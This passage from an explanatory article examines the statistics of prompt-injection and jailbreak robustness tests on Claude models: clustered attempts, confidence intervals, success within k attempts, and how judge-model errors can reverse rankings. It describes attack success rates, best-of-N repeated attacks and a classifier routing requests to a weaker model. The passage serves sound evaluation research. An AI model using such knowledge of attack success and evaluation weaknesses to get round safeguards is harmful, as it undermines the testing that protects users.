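Sonnet 5's lead over Opus 5 is harder to judge. If all attempts were independent, its z-score would be 4.7. Allowing for attempts in the same scenario being related, z can be anywhere from 1.7 to 3.4, depending on how the successes were distributed across scenarios and how much the two models failed in the same ones (own calculation). The threshold for significance after correcting for six comparisons is about 2.6, which falls inside that range. Anthropic describes Sonnet 5 as its strongest model in this test, which may well be right, but readers would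 need the results per scenario to check it. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) describes a statistical model that handles shared questions, groups of questions and more than two language models together.

With Anthropic's strongest safeguards switched on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios, which The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports as a success rate of zero. The Wilson interval for the share of vulnerable scenarios runs from 0% to 2.9%. Treating the 1,290 attempts as independent would lower the upper end to 0.3%, which is too optimistic (own calculation). Neither interval covers kinds of attack that nobody tried. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) studies such rare failures and distinguishes gaps in the evidence that more data would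 close from those it would not.

### Forty scenarios, fourteen scenarios and a changed system

The same system card includes two tests with fewer scenarios but 200 attempts on each. In the coding test, with 40 scenarios, attacks succeeded in 0.56% of attempts on Opus 5 and 0.31% on Sonnet 5. The difference is significant if all 8,000 attempts per model are treated as independent (z = 2.4). If we account for attempts being grouped by scenario, but treat the two models' scenarios as separate samples, z is at most 1.5. In the computer-use test, with 14 scenarios, the rates were 0.54% for Opus 5 and 2.25% for Sonnet 5, and Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 is more robust. Opus 5's roughly 15 successful attacks all came from one scenario, and Sonnet 5's came from four. Even if Sonnet 5 did worse in all four and equally well in the others, an exact sign test, which counts only which model did worse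 in each scenario, would give a p-value of 0.125 (own calculation).

The attempts within a scenario may not be independent either. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 corrects an error in both tests, where Gray Swan had labelled some July runs "without thinking" although the newer models were thinking. Sonnet 5 therefore had two computer-use results with thinking, 2.25% and 6.04%, on the same 14 scenarios. The choice of scenarios can't explain this difference, which would have a z of about 7 if attempts were independent (own calculation). Either the two thinking settings differed in some important way, or the attempts within a run depended on one another, which is plausible when the attacker learns from earlier attempts. If the attempts were dependent, even the W term in the variance formula is too small.

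The September results also show that one model name can refer to different systems. In the coding test, Opus 5's success rate rose from 0.56% to 2.68%, and the number of scenarios with a success rose from 13 to 27. Sonnet 5's rate hardly changed (0.31% and 0.30%). Opus 5's rate probably rose because a safety classifier had begun passing some requests to the older, less robust Opus 4.8, which produced 57% of the valid responses in the Opus 5 test and none in the Sonnet 5 test. An interval calculated from July's 40 scenarios could not have allowed for this change, because it applies only to the July configuration.

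### Success within k attempts

An attacker who can try again needs only one success. Many studies therefore report the share of prompts on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a prompt has success probability p and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and the score is the average of this over all prompts. It depends on how the probabilities are distributed as well as on their mean, so it can put two models in a different order from the single-attempt rate. Suppose that attacks on model A succeed with a probability of 10% on every prompt. On model B, they succeed with a probability of 75% on a fifth of the prompts and never on the rest (own calculation):

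| Measure | Model A | Model B | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt succeeds | 10% | 15% | A |
| At least one of 10 succeeds | 65% | 20% | B |
| All of 3 succeed | 0.1% | 8.4% | A |

*The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes the measure in the last row, for any number of attempts, to find attacks that work reliably. The score on this measure falls as the number of attempts grows, whereas the score for at least one success rises.

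The ranking of two models also reverses between measures in Anthropic's September results, for a stronger attacker in the coding test. This attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts on Fable 5.1 and 40.30% on Sonnet 5 without thinking. But it broke Sonnet 5 at least once in all 40 scenarios, and Fable 5.1 in 38. A difference of two scenarios is too small to show which model is more robust by the second measure (p = 0.5 in the exact paired test, own calculation).

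Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, object to studies that compare success rates based on different rules for counting repeated attempts. They liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. In their test with 100 harmful prompts, the average single-attempt success rate was mostly flat across sampling temperatures, except at the highest, but the distribution of success probabilities across prompts changed greatly. Two settings with almost the same single-attempt rate can therefore differ in how much an attacker gains from trying again.

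Success rates published for different numbers of attempts give some idea of how much prompts differ. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* lists rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If every attempt had the same 4.7% chance, the rate would be 38% after ten and 99% after 100 (own calculation). The reported rate after 100 is much lower, which suggests that some targets are very hard to break even with many attempts.

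*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses this variation to predict success within many attempts from only a few. It assumes that the success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The expected share of prompts with at least one success in N attempts is then

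1 − B(α, β + N) / B(α, β)

where B( , ) is the beta function, a standard mathematical function unrelated to the variance B above. For the earlier example with a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 0.3, α is 0.4 and β is 0.93, so 67% of prompts would have a success within ten attempts. If every prompt had a probability of 30%, it would be 97% (own calculation).

This saves many attempts, but a prediction for large N depends heavily on prompts with very small success probabilities. Ten failed attempts can't reliably distinguish a success probability of 0 from one of 1%, but over 1,000 attempts an attack would almost certainly succeed at 1% and never at 0. The choice of prompts also remains a source of uncertainty. Testing whether an attack succeeds within k attempts gives one yes or no per prompt, so with n prompts the confidence interval is that of a proportion estimated from n observations,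 even if k is 200.

### Judges that make more mistakes on some models

Comparing the models requires deciding whether each attempt succeeded. In Anthropic's browser test, a program could decide this because the agent either carried out the instruction or did not. For harmful text, researchers often use another language model as a judge, and its mistakes can favour one of the models being compared.

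Let r be the true success rate. If the judge misses a share m of the real successes and wrongly counts a share f of the failures, the measured rate is

r(1 − m) + (1 − r)f

Suppose the true rate is 20% for model A and 24% for model B, and f is 5% for both. Suppose also that the judge misses 10% of the successes on A and 34% on B. The measured rates are then 22.0% for A and 19.6% for B, so the less robust model appears more robust (own calculation). Using more prompts would narrow the interval around the measured difference but would not correct this error.

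A gap of 24 points in the share of successful attacks that a judge misses is realistic. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changes such as a different output style could raise this share by up to 24 points on the same dataset. Language models differ in style, and some defences change it on purpose. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes a defence that trains models to respond to unsafe requests with incoherent text, which may make judging less reliable. When it compared judges with human labels, the judges did no better than chance on average on the kinds of responses that robustness tests produce.

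*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) compares two common judges on responses from 25 models to 300 harmful prompts under ten attack methods. How much the judges disagreed depended substantially on the model and the attack, so switching judges could change a ranking. *INFUSE* (2026), a test of prompt injection in agents, reports an average success rate of 19.6% when a language model judges the runs and 15.4% when fixed rules do. With more than 20,000 runs, the standard error would be about 0.3 points if the runs were independent (own calculation), so the choice of judge affects the result far more than the randomness of single runs.

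The judge's mistakes add up when a prompt counts as broken after a single success. If a model never gives a harmful answer but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses at random, about 40% of prompts will count as broken within 50 attempts (own calculation). *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests that judge errors explain part of the reported gains from attacks that rely on many attempts.

Researchers can correct for these errors if people label a random sample of responses from each model separately. The labels give estimates of m and f for each model, and solving the formula above for r gives

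r = (measured rate − f) / (1 − m − f)

For models A and B, this recovers the true rates of 20% and 24%. The estimates of m and f also have sampling error, which the interval for the difference has to include. A bootstrap can include it by resampling the labelled responses as well as the prompts. If people label only 50 real successes on model B, the miss rate of 34% has a standard error of 6.7 points. That alone adds about 2.6 points to the standard error of B's corrected rate (own calculation), so a four-point gap between the models would remain unresolved.
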